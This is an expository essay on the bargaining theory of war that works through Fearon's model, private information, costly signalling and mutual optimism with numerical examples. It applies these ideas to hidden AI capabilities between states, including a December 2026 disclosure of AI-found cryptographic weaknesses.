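# The Bargaining Theory of War and AI-Driven Shifts in Power

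## Why states fight when a settlement would cost less

The bargaining theory of war is a branch of political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. States quarrel over territory, trade, influence and weapons, and most of these quarrels end in a deal. A few end in fighting, which kills people, costs money and often ends in a deal anyway. Scholars use the theory to explain why negotiation failed in those few cases.

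Suppose two states fight over a province, and the war leaves one of them holding two thirds of it. Soldiers have died and towns have been ruined on both sides. If the states had agreed on the same border before fighting, each would have held the same land and avoided the deaths and destruction. Both would have been better off, even if the winner thinks the war was well worth it. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this inefficiency the central puzzle about war, and most later work starts from his treatment of it.

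Many familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight instead of settling. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe an older scholarship that looked for the aggressor's motive, such as land, status or a ruler's ego, and treated that motive as a sufficient explanation. But two states can both want a province badly and still divide it. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain much either. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1959 book *Man, the State, and War* made this a standard explanation, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon replied that if force is costly whoever wins, we still have to explain why states would ever choose it over an agreement.

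### The model

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, which dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, win or lose, both greater than zero.

A's expected value for war is then

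p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a,

and B's, by the same sum, is 1 − p − b.

A can always choose to fight, so it will reject any share smaller than p − a and prefer any larger share to war. B gets 1 − x from a settlement, so it prefers the settlement when 1 − x > 1 − p − b, or x < p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful division of the disputed good to war when A's share is between p − a and p + b. (At either end point, one side is indifferent.) This interval is the **bargaining range**. Its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war. Since both costs are positive, the range always exists.

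Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, reaches the same result by adding the two sides' values for war. They sum to 1 − (a + b), which is less than the full 1 that a peaceful settlement divides. A settlement can therefore give each side what it would expect from war and leave a + b to share.

Suppose A, the stronger side, would win with probability p = 0.6, and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

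| Share for A | Share for B | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.35 | −0.10 |

The gains in every row add up to 0.25, the amount the war would have destroyed. At a share of 0.60, each side receives a portion equal to its chance of winning and saves its own cost of fighting. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that when the two sides agree on the odds, a split in proportion to military strength is always acceptable to both.

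Two states can each expect to gain more from a war than they lose and still do better by settling. In the example, A expects 0.60 of the prize at a cost of 0.10, and B expects 0.40 at a cost of 0.15. The common argument that wars happen when each side expects a net gain is therefore wrong, because it compares war with getting nothing instead of with the deal the two sides could have made.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a and b reflect both how much damage each side expects and how much it cares about winning. Ten thousand deaths are a much smaller cost, in these terms, to a state fighting for its survival than to one fighting over a fishing bank. The model therefore represents a more determined state as one with lower costs.

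In Slantchev's analysis, the existing border affects how the two states reach a deal but not whether they reach one, even though a state that holds less than it could win has a reason to attack. Suppose A currently holds 0.90. B's remaining 0.10 is worse than the 0.25 it expects from war, so B's threat to attack is believable. But war is worth only 0.50 to A, so A would rather give up 0.15 or somewhat more than fight. The border moves peacefully to a point inside the bargaining range. The two states can't both have a believable threat, because A would fight only if it held less than 0.50, and B only if A held more than 0.75.

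### What greater strength changes

If A grows stronger, so that p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the costs stay the same, the range shifts by 0.20 in A's favour, to between 0.70 and 0.95, but its width doesn't change. B will get less from the negotiation, but has just as much to gain from reaching a settlement as before. In Lake and Wan's summary, power affects who does better in a settlement "but not the probability of war".

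A range of acceptable settlements exists even when A is certain to win. With p = 1, A's value for war is 0.90, so A's share in a settlement can range from 0.90 to the whole prize. B can keep up to a tenth, because A would give up that much to avoid fighting. Paul Kecskemeti developed an early version of this idea in *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Slantchev recounts that a US senator saw the study as defeatist, and that Congress then banned the use of tax money to study surrender.

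Weaker states have often accepted lopsided bargains of this kind. Baliga and Sjöström cite two cases. In 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Centuries later, after the balance of power had shifted against Rome, it paid barbarians to stay away.

This reasoning applies when both sides can see their relative strength and it stays constant. If the weapons that make A stronger also lower either side's cost of fighting, then a or b falls and the bargaining range does narrow. If both sides expect p to change later, the declining state may prefer to fight while its odds are still good, which is the logic of preventive war.

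Lake and Wan note that war turned out to be rare once researchers counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, not only those that did. War should be rare if states normally settle, but its rarity is weak evidence for bargaining theory because many other theories also imply it.

### What the result assumes

The bargaining range always exists *in the model*, and the proof leans on four assumptions.

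In this theory, each state is a unitary actor, meaning that it weighs the costs and benefits of war as one person would. This excludes cases where leaders collect the gains while their citizens bear the costs.

Fearon's argument assumes that states can divide the prize as finely as they need to. Otherwise, every available settlement might fall outside the range that both sides prefer to war. Fearon thought this a mild assumption, because most disputes involve several issues and because states can make side payments, or compensation in some other good. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

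The argument assumes that the two sides know the odds. Strictly, Fearon needs only that both states understand there is one true value of p, even if they disagree about what it is, since they can then work out that there must be a deal both prefer to war. But knowing that a deal exists is not much help in finding it. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8 and B believes its own chance is 0.7, then with the costs above A will hold out for 0.70 of the prize and B for 0.55, which adds up to 1.25 times the prize.

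Finally, neither side has a strong taste for risk. The calculations so far treat both states as indifferent between a sure half of the prize and a coin toss for all of it. Most governments are probably more cautious than that, and caution widens the range of settlements both sides would accept. Suppose each side values a share x at the square root of x, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71. War is still worth 0.50 to A, but a sure share of only 0.25 is now just as good, and B's war value of 0.25 corresponds to a sure share of about 0.06. The range widens from 0.50–0.75 to roughly 0.25–0.94. Fearon shows that if both sides are cautious in this way, a range exists even when war costs nothing.

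A taste for risk, by contrast, shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and a strong taste can eliminate it. If each side values a share x at x squared, A will accept no less than 0.71 of the prize and B no less than 0.50, so no deal can satisfy both. Fearon compares a ruler with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though he names Hitler as a possible example.

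Slantchev points out that the model also assumes peace costs nothing. In practice, states pay for the armies that hold a settlement in place, and a war that eliminated the rival would end that expense. Suppose that in the example this spending came to 0.13 for each side over the years. The total of 0.26 would exceed the 0.25 that the war would destroy, leaving no bargaining range.

Researchers who use the theory don't think these assumptions describe real governments very well. Lake and Wan compare the model to Galileo's idealised motion in a vacuum, and the comparison seems right to the extent that researchers are interested in the friction. The model implies that a deal should exist, so anyone explaining a particular war has to find what prevented it.

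### Three ways the deal can fail

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. It can block a deal because each state has an incentive to bluff or conceal what it knows to get better terms. A commitment problem prevents a deal that both sides prefer to war when one of them would later gain by breaking it and no outside authority could enforce it. An indivisible stake is a disputed good that the parties cannot or will not divide, and it can leave no available outcome inside the bargaining range.

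Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could in principle lead to war, but found this explanation much less convincing than the others. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that such cases are really commitment problems.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war between rational states, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, an observer can use the theory to identify dangerous situations, but it will do badly at predicting the year a war breaks out.

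Fearon presented his work as reorganizing a very large literature around one question, not as a set of new ideas. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had already used game theory to treat conflict as bargaining, in which both sides want to avoid disaster and each wants the larger share. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had compared diplomats to merchants haggling over a price, and had traced most wars to disagreements about relative strength. In 1985 Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator wrote that both parties to a war would usually be better off if the expected loser compensated the expected winner, and in the same year James Morrow introduced the idea of a bargaining range. Fearon mostly added a stricter standard, under which a rationalist explanation of war must show why states failed to settle as well as why they had a reason to fight. Lake and Wan report that this approach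 has since replaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

### Terms for AI and nuclear weapons

**Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Usage varies a good deal. Each essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses its own definition or none. **Superintelligence** is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Fearon, who contributed an essay to the 2025 collection, regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as more of a placeholder than a definition. He thinks it is more useful to ask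 what such a system could *not* do.

**Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to much stronger AI, which may be fast or slow. The argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems can do AI research, so better systems build still better ones. This loop could include chip design and manufacture as well as software. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on AI coding agents. They also note that sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. In a slow takeoff, states would at least have time to adapt.

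A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist the state that holds it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder could keep its position indefinitely, and they consider it far from clear that AI could give any state such a lead. In the model, this means *p* is close to 1 against everybody and *a* is close to zero. A bargaining range still exists, but any deal within it gives the leader nearly all of the prize, and the other side has almost nothing left to bargain with.

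A **secure second strike** means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Fearon's example in the Kreps and colleagues collection is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. The simplest way to model this is through the costs of war. An invader might be nearly certain to win on the battlefield and still lose several of its own cities, so its cost, a, is enormous and its value for war is very low. Fearon describes this as a change from a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, to an auction, in which states bid by running nuclear risks and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

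AI could change every quantity in the model. Better targeting, or the ability to break into an enemy's military networks, would change p between conventional forces, though Fearon doubts that it would let anyone conquer a state with a secure second strike. AI could also raise or lower the costs of war. If it improved a state's nuclear first strike, that state would expect less retaliation, while new ways of harming a distant population would raise the costs for everyone. AI could also change what each side can observe. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images give a fair idea of a rival's data centres, but it is far harder to tell from afar which algorithms are running inside them or what the resulting systems can do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that existing assessments of its abilities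 are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about where the bargaining range lies, even when one exists.

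## Hidden AI progress and the incentive to conceal or bluff

If two governments disagree about their odds of winning a war because each knows something the other doesn't, they could share what they know, agree on the odds, and find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon therefore argues that private information can't explain a war by itself. Something must also keep the governments from sharing it, and he argues that each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows to get a better deal.

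States sometimes bluff about their strength. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over its military parades several times, looping them back beyond the horizon, so that foreign observers would overcount them. But a state may also hide its strength, because a rival that knew about it could prepare or guard against a first strike. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's military. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suspected that the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy was one reason. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a more accurate view of its strength.

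### Making a demand without knowing the rival's strength

In the simplest version of the problem, A names the share it wants, and B either accepts or fights. Suppose only B knows whether it has made an AI breakthrough with military uses. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if B has not made the breakthrough, but only 0.4 if it has. War costs each side 0.1.

A weak B, without the breakthrough, expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, so it will let A take up to 0.8. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and will let A take no more than 0.5. A therefore has two demands worth considering. Either kind of B accepts a demand of 0.5. Only a weak B accepts 0.8, while a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. (A demand between the two gets less from a weak B and still provokes a strong one.)

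Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B is strong. The larger demand is then worth

(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.5q

to A, against a certain 0.5 from the safe demand. A prefers the larger demand whenever q is below 0.6. At q = 0.5, for instance, A accepts an even chance of war in order to gain 0.05 on average. A hasn't misjudged anything here. It knows the gamble it is taking, and if B turns out to be strong, the two fight even though both would have preferred any share for A between 0.3 and 0.5.

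The same steps give a general rule. Write p for A's chance of winning against a weak B and p − d for its chance against a strong one, so that d is the gap in the odds. With costs a and b, the safe demand is p − d + b and the larger one is p + b. A prefers the larger demand when

(1 − q)(p + b) + q(p − d − a) > p − d + b,

which simplifies to

q < d / (d + a + b).

The threshold is the gap in the odds divided by the gap plus the two costs.

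| Gap in odds | Combined cost of war | A makes the larger demand if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The more a secret breakthrough would improve B's odds in a war, the more willing A is to gamble that B doesn't have one, because playing it safe means conceding a great deal to a B that may not have one. This is worrying for AI if hidden progress could change the odds that much. A is less willing to gamble when war would be more destructive, which is one reason to expect more caution between nuclear powers.

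The chance of war is also highest just below the threshold, where A thinks B is quite likely to be strong, but not likely enough for A to make the safe demand. Above the threshold, A makes the safe demand and the chance of war drops to zero.

In Fearon's own version, A knows the odds of winning but not B's costs of fighting, which can take any value in a range. A raises its demand until the extra gain no longer justifies the extra risk, and Fearon proves that some risk of war remains if A's costs are small enough. The two states may therefore fight even though they agree about their relative strength. A government that knew everything about its rival's AI could still misjudge how much the rival cared about Taiwan.

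### Talk and costly signals

A strong B could try to avoid war by announcing its breakthrough, but a weak B would make the same announcement. If A believed it, A would cut its demand from 0.8 to 0.5, and the bluff would earn B an extra 0.3. So A learns nothing. Fearon proves that when announcements cost nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays where it was. (The proof covers cases in which A doesn't pick its demand at random.)

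He finds the same difficulty in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to issue it whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

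A costly signal is an action that a weaker or less determined state would not want to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically if he or she failed to carry them out.

A signal can use up a lot of resources and still fail to show that B is strong. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, A captures everything that peace saves, so a strong B gains nothing by being believed. Suppose instead that the two sides split the savings equally, given what A believes about B. A then offers 0.6 if it thinks B is strong and 0.3 if it thinks B is weak, so a weak B would give up as much as 0.3 to pass as strong. A strong B that A mistakes for a weak one can still fight and get 0.5, so it gains only 0.1 from being recognized. If a signal uses up the same amount for both, A can't use it to tell them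 apart, because any amount large enough to stop a weak B from bluffing is more than a strong B would give up to be believed.

B can signal strength by running a risk of war, which a strong B is more willing to do because it has less to fear from fighting. With these numbers, though, the risk would have to be at least three in four to stop a weak B from bluffing. Fearon concludes that costly signals don't in general remove the danger of war by miscalculation, and may even increase it.

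A demonstration looks like a much better way for B to prove what it can do. If B can break into a well-defended computer network, it can do so in front of A's experts with little extra effort, which it couldn't do if it were bluffing. But demonstrating the ability can also weaken it.

### Capabilities that lose their value once shown

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts weapons such as tanks, which still work after the enemy has seen them, with "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once a rival knows about them. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it feared the Soviet navy would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of this ability. Rivals would probably not believe a state that claimed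 such an ability without demonstrating it.

In the model, a strong B will keep its breakthrough secret if revealing it would let A develop an effective enough countermeasure. Suppose the countermeasure would raise A's chance of winning by m. With an equal split, revealing the breakthrough would reduce B's share from 0.6 to 0.6 − m. If B stays silent and A takes it for weak, B fights and gets 0.5. B therefore does better to reveal only if m is less than 0.1, which is half the combined cost of the war. If A could patch the flaw completely, m would be 0.3, and B would get 0.3 by revealing its strength, compared with 0.5 by hiding it and fighting. A state may therefore rationally withhold proof that would prevent a war.

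Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a secret capability ask whether they have another way to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond. They describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It was hard to replace and apparently easy to counter, so the Americans kept it secret. The Reagan administration readily revealed its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, because the interception method was ordinary and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an overhaul. In a later paper, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to signal a secret capability when it is easy to replace and hard for the rival to counter.

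A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, favours this approach and adds that forces can't practise realistically with a weapon kept totally secret.

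However, partial disclosure invites suspicion because it also suits a bluffer. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can reveal just enough to make its competitors spend money defending against something they only half understand. Appearances mislead even specialists. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ships because their missiles and guns were crowded on deck, but the American ships, which carried their missiles inside the hull, were superior.

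### What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

Chips and data centres are like tanks, because a data centre keeps its computing power when a rival spots it by satellite. Algorithms, unreleased models and cyber tools are more like submarine tracking. A rival that learns how a new training method works can copy it, and one that learns which software flaw an attack relies on can fix the flaw. States therefore have the strongest reasons to hide the parts of AI that are already hardest for rivals to observe.

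Public benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, give rivals a minimum estimate of a company's abilities but don't reveal what it has held back. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A foreign government testing the public version would therefore underestimate the model, although OpenAI had disclosed that stronger abilities existed. Axios also describes OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models are not too dangerous. Each company has commercial reasons both to talk up its models and to play them down, which makes its claims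 harder for a foreign government to interpret.

Published research is better evidence, at least when outsiders can check it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One was on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why the first was easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone given the code could confirm that it recovers secret keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to check, because even with a computer-checked proof, experts may have to confirm that the theorem has been stated correctly.

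Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic gave up little by publishing. Publications are generally a limited guide to a rival's capabilities, because the results it loses least by revealing are often the ones that matter least in a war.

Espionage could fill some of the gap. Delaney thinks that a government with a few spies in its rival's leading AI project would have decent knowledge of the project's abilities and plans. In the game above, this helps even if B never finds out about the spying, because A lowers its demand if it learns that B is strong. But a rival can also feed spies false information. The deception over stealth was possible because French intelligence had obtained a dossier on what Soviet agents were collecting, which allowed the Americans to tailor their lies to it.

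It is hard to tell from public evidence how well any government's spies were doing inside AI companies in 2026. Without spies or an agreement allowing inspections, a rival could count chips and read published results but would have to guess at the rest. The events of December 2026 suggest that a rival could miss a lot this way.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the newer American standards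 for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

A rival government has good reason to believe that the discoveries are real. The companies backed their claims at their own expense, moving their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti, who calls this kind of warning from the NSA "quite rare". British officials also confirmed that the discovery existed, so a bluff would have required two competing companies and two governments to keep to the same false story.

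The early switch is weaker evidence of how *serious* the discoveries are. The threat of quantum computers was already a reason for everyone to switch, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the process. A company with a fairly minor finding might well have switched early too.

Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government revealed whether the discoveries merely weaken the affected standards or break them completely. A rival can't tell which from the reassurance that there was no immediate threat. If American agencies could read its messages, they would want it to stay calm, and if they couldn't, the reassurance would be true. Their advice to abandon the old standards is more informative, because a government planning to exploit the weaknesses would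 prefer its rivals to keep using those standards. But abandoning them doesn't protect messages already intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries were storing encrypted information to decrypt later, and a rival will assume that American agencies do so too.

The rest was hard to keep secret. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption. Others speculated online. Johnson describes fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

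The answers to Green and Long's two questions both favoured disclosure here. Two laboratories had found weaknesses separately, so others probably could, and large organisations need years to replace their encryption. The United States also depends on this cryptography, and it could not warn its own banks and contractors without foreign governments hearing too. A country worried mainly about its own defences would have published much the same statement, so a rival can't treat it simply as a show of strength.

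The companies could perhaps have proved more. If they had a complete break, they could have invited a rival to choose a message and then forged a signature on it without showing how. But the rival would then have known which algorithm was vulnerable, and so what to replace first and where to point its own AI models. If the companies had only a speed-up, they might have had nothing practical to demonstrate, and a convincing proof could have revealed the method.

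The statement did give rivals credible evidence that American companies had unreleased models capable of new and damaging mathematics, and that outsiders had not known about the results for some time. In the game, this raises q, the rival's estimate of the probability that it faces a strong opponent. A rise from 0.5 to 0.65 would prevent a war, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would change nothing because the rival would still make the larger demand. A disclosure this vague does little to help a government judge which side of the threshold it is on.

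Real governments may not revise their estimates this way. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent stood firm in a crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. If the same pattern holds for AI, a rival might treat the December statement as evidence of American intentions without changing its estimate of American strength.

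## Mutual optimism about untested AI capabilities

Baliga and Sjöström quote Geoffrey Blainey's view that when a crisis ends in war, it is usually because "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Each government expects to do well by fighting, so each asks for more than the other will give. Unlike in the game above, where only B had a secret, both governments can each know encouraging things about their own forces, and both hold out.

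Two sides are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. At least one estimate must be too high, since the true chances add up to one. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two sides don't both have to think they are likely to win. For example, estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 add up to 1.1.

A little optimism does no harm. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at P and B puts its own at Q. A will accept no share below P − a, and B none below Q − b. No division can satisfy both when these minimum demands add up to more than the whole prize, which happens when

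P + Q > 1 + a + b.

The sum of the two estimates must therefore exceed one by more than the combined cost of the war. With the costs from the first example, 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, the sum must be more than 1.25.

| A's estimate of its chances | B's estimate of its chances | Sum | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0 |
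| 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | None (demands exceed the prize by 0.25) |

If the combined cost of war is as large as the prize, optimism can't eliminate the bargaining range, because the two sides' estimated probabilities of winning can't add up to more than two.

Overconfidence differs from mutual optimism because it depends on how one side's estimate compares with the truth. If A's real chance of winning is 0.6 and A believes it is 0.9, A is badly overconfident, but B will still make a deal if it puts its own chance at 0.2. Two governments can also be mutually optimistic without any psychological bias, if each has good news about its own forces that the other hasn't heard.

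One-sided ignorance can also cause a war while a bargaining range remains open. In the game above, when A thought B equally likely to be strong or weak, A put its own chance of winning at 0.55. A strong B put its own at 0.6. The sum is 1.15, less than the 1.2 needed to close the range at those costs, so the two fought only because A risked war for a better deal.

An untested weapon can create a large disagreement out of one question, which is whether it works. Suppose A has an AI system for planning air strikes. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if the system works in combat and 0.4 if it doesn't. A is 90 percent sure that it works, while B thinks the chance is 20 percent. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.76 and B puts its own at 0.52, for a total of 1.28. Slantchev gives the general rule, which is that no deal exists when

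(difference in beliefs) × (difference in odds) > a + b.

Here that is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which exceeds the cost of 0.25. If a working system raised A's chance of winning only from 0.4 to 0.6, the two sides could disagree completely about whether it worked and still have room for a deal, because their estimates of A's chance would differ by at most 0.2.

### Why rational optimism should undermine itself

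Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, notes that it isn't clear how rational countries could be mutually optimistic. If B has heard about A's new system and is still willing to fight, B may know something that A doesn't, which should make A less confident. A's willingness to fight should make B less confident for the same reason.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a point from the other player, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A 4 gives Alice slightly better than even odds against a random roll. But Bob won't agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he has agreed, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves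 only sixes, but two sixes tie and both players still pay the fee, so they never play.

Their theorem extends this reasoning to war. It rests on five assumptions:

- The two sides share a prior. Before either receives any private information, they assign the same probabilities to everything, so all their later disagreements come from what each has learned.
- Both reason correctly from what they learn, including from the absence of news.
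- War costs more than a settlement, and both know it.
- War takes two. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on which of them chose it.
- When war is about to happen, that fact is common knowledge: both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions, there is no equilibrium with war. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given what the other does. In every situation where the two sides would fight, A must expect its chance of winning to be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, a. The same condition therefore holds on average across all these situations, and it holds for B too, with cost b. Because the coming war is common knowledge and the sides share a prior, they average over the same situations with the same weights. Their average chances of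 winning must then add up to one, and so must their average settlement shares. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + a + b, which is impossible when war is costly.

The theorem survives some bad reasoning as well. Fey and Ramsay show that it still holds when leaders ignore unwelcome news or miss what a silence implies, as long as they never rule out the truth and their errors have a certain structure. (Any two sets of possibilities that a leader might entertain must either not overlap or sit one inside the other.)

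It does require leaders to become less confident of winning when an opponent stands firm, and Fearon knew of no clear case of that.

### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can impose a settlement. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war over a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The proposed settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first can choose to negotiate, and the second must then accept 0.2. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so peace in this example comes from the rule that lets one state impose it. A real state in the second one's position could attack.

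Fey and Ramsay chose the rule to test whether optimism by itself causes war. They wanted a setting in which war stops as soon as one side ceases to be optimistic, and they argue that the take-it-or-leave-it game doesn't provide one. When B rejects A's demand, A learns that B is strong, and A would then like to make a better offer. If the two had a hot line, one of them would call the other, but the game doesn't allow a new offer.

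Slantchev and Tarar answer that a single rejection may not end A's optimism. In their example, B's chance of winning could be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and war costs each side 0.1. Suppose A thinks there is a 1/3 probability that it faces the middle B and a 0.3 probability that it faces the strongest. A does best to offer 0.15, which only the weakest B would accept. A refusal rules out the weakest B, but A still thinks it slightly more likely than not that it faces the middle one. If A could make a second offer, it would offer 0.40, and the strongest B would refuse again and fight.

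They also think that governments in a crisis learn less from each other than dice players do, because readiness to fight is a much less reliable sign of strength than readiness to bet. A player with a 2 gains nothing by pretending to want a game, but a weak state may gain a good deal by pretending to want a war, because its rival might make concessions to avoid one.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic whenever it thinks B is unlikely enough to be strong that the larger demand is worth the risk. Fey and Ramsay use the word only for a side that expects more from war than from the settlement. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they accept that war can occur in models where either side can start one, but argue that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for it.

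Slantchev and Tarar seem to have the better argument about real crises, since a dissatisfied state can attack without anyone's consent. Baliga and Sjöström also report a result that favours Blainey. When military strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because only a risk of war keeps weak states from bluffing. But a government surprised by its rival's willingness to fight should still ask what it has missed, as the theorem implies.

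### Disagreements that information doesn't settle

The theorem also doesn't apply if the two sides start with different priors. Each side may then know exactly why the other is confident and still think the other is wrong.

Slantchev describes a case of mutual optimism from 416 BC, although he doesn't call it that. Athens landed an army on the neutral island of Melos and demanded tribute. The Melians were hopelessly outnumbered, but said that the gods would favour their just cause and that their Spartan kinsmen would come to help. The Athenians heard these reasons in full and thought them delusional. No help came, and Athens took the city, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

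Modern governments can disagree in this way about military doctrine. Slantchev gives the example of a state that trusts its methods of attack facing one that trusts its methods of defence. With AI, one government might think that the most capable models will decide a war, because they will find the most software flaws and produce the best plans, while its rival might think that factories will decide it. Fearon leans towards the second view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He suggests that the largest military gains from AGI may go to whichever state uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient, a task that depends on political and organisational ability. If one state had the best models and the other the best factories, both could expect to win even if they agreed on every fact about each other's chips, models and production lines, so inspections would not help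 them much.

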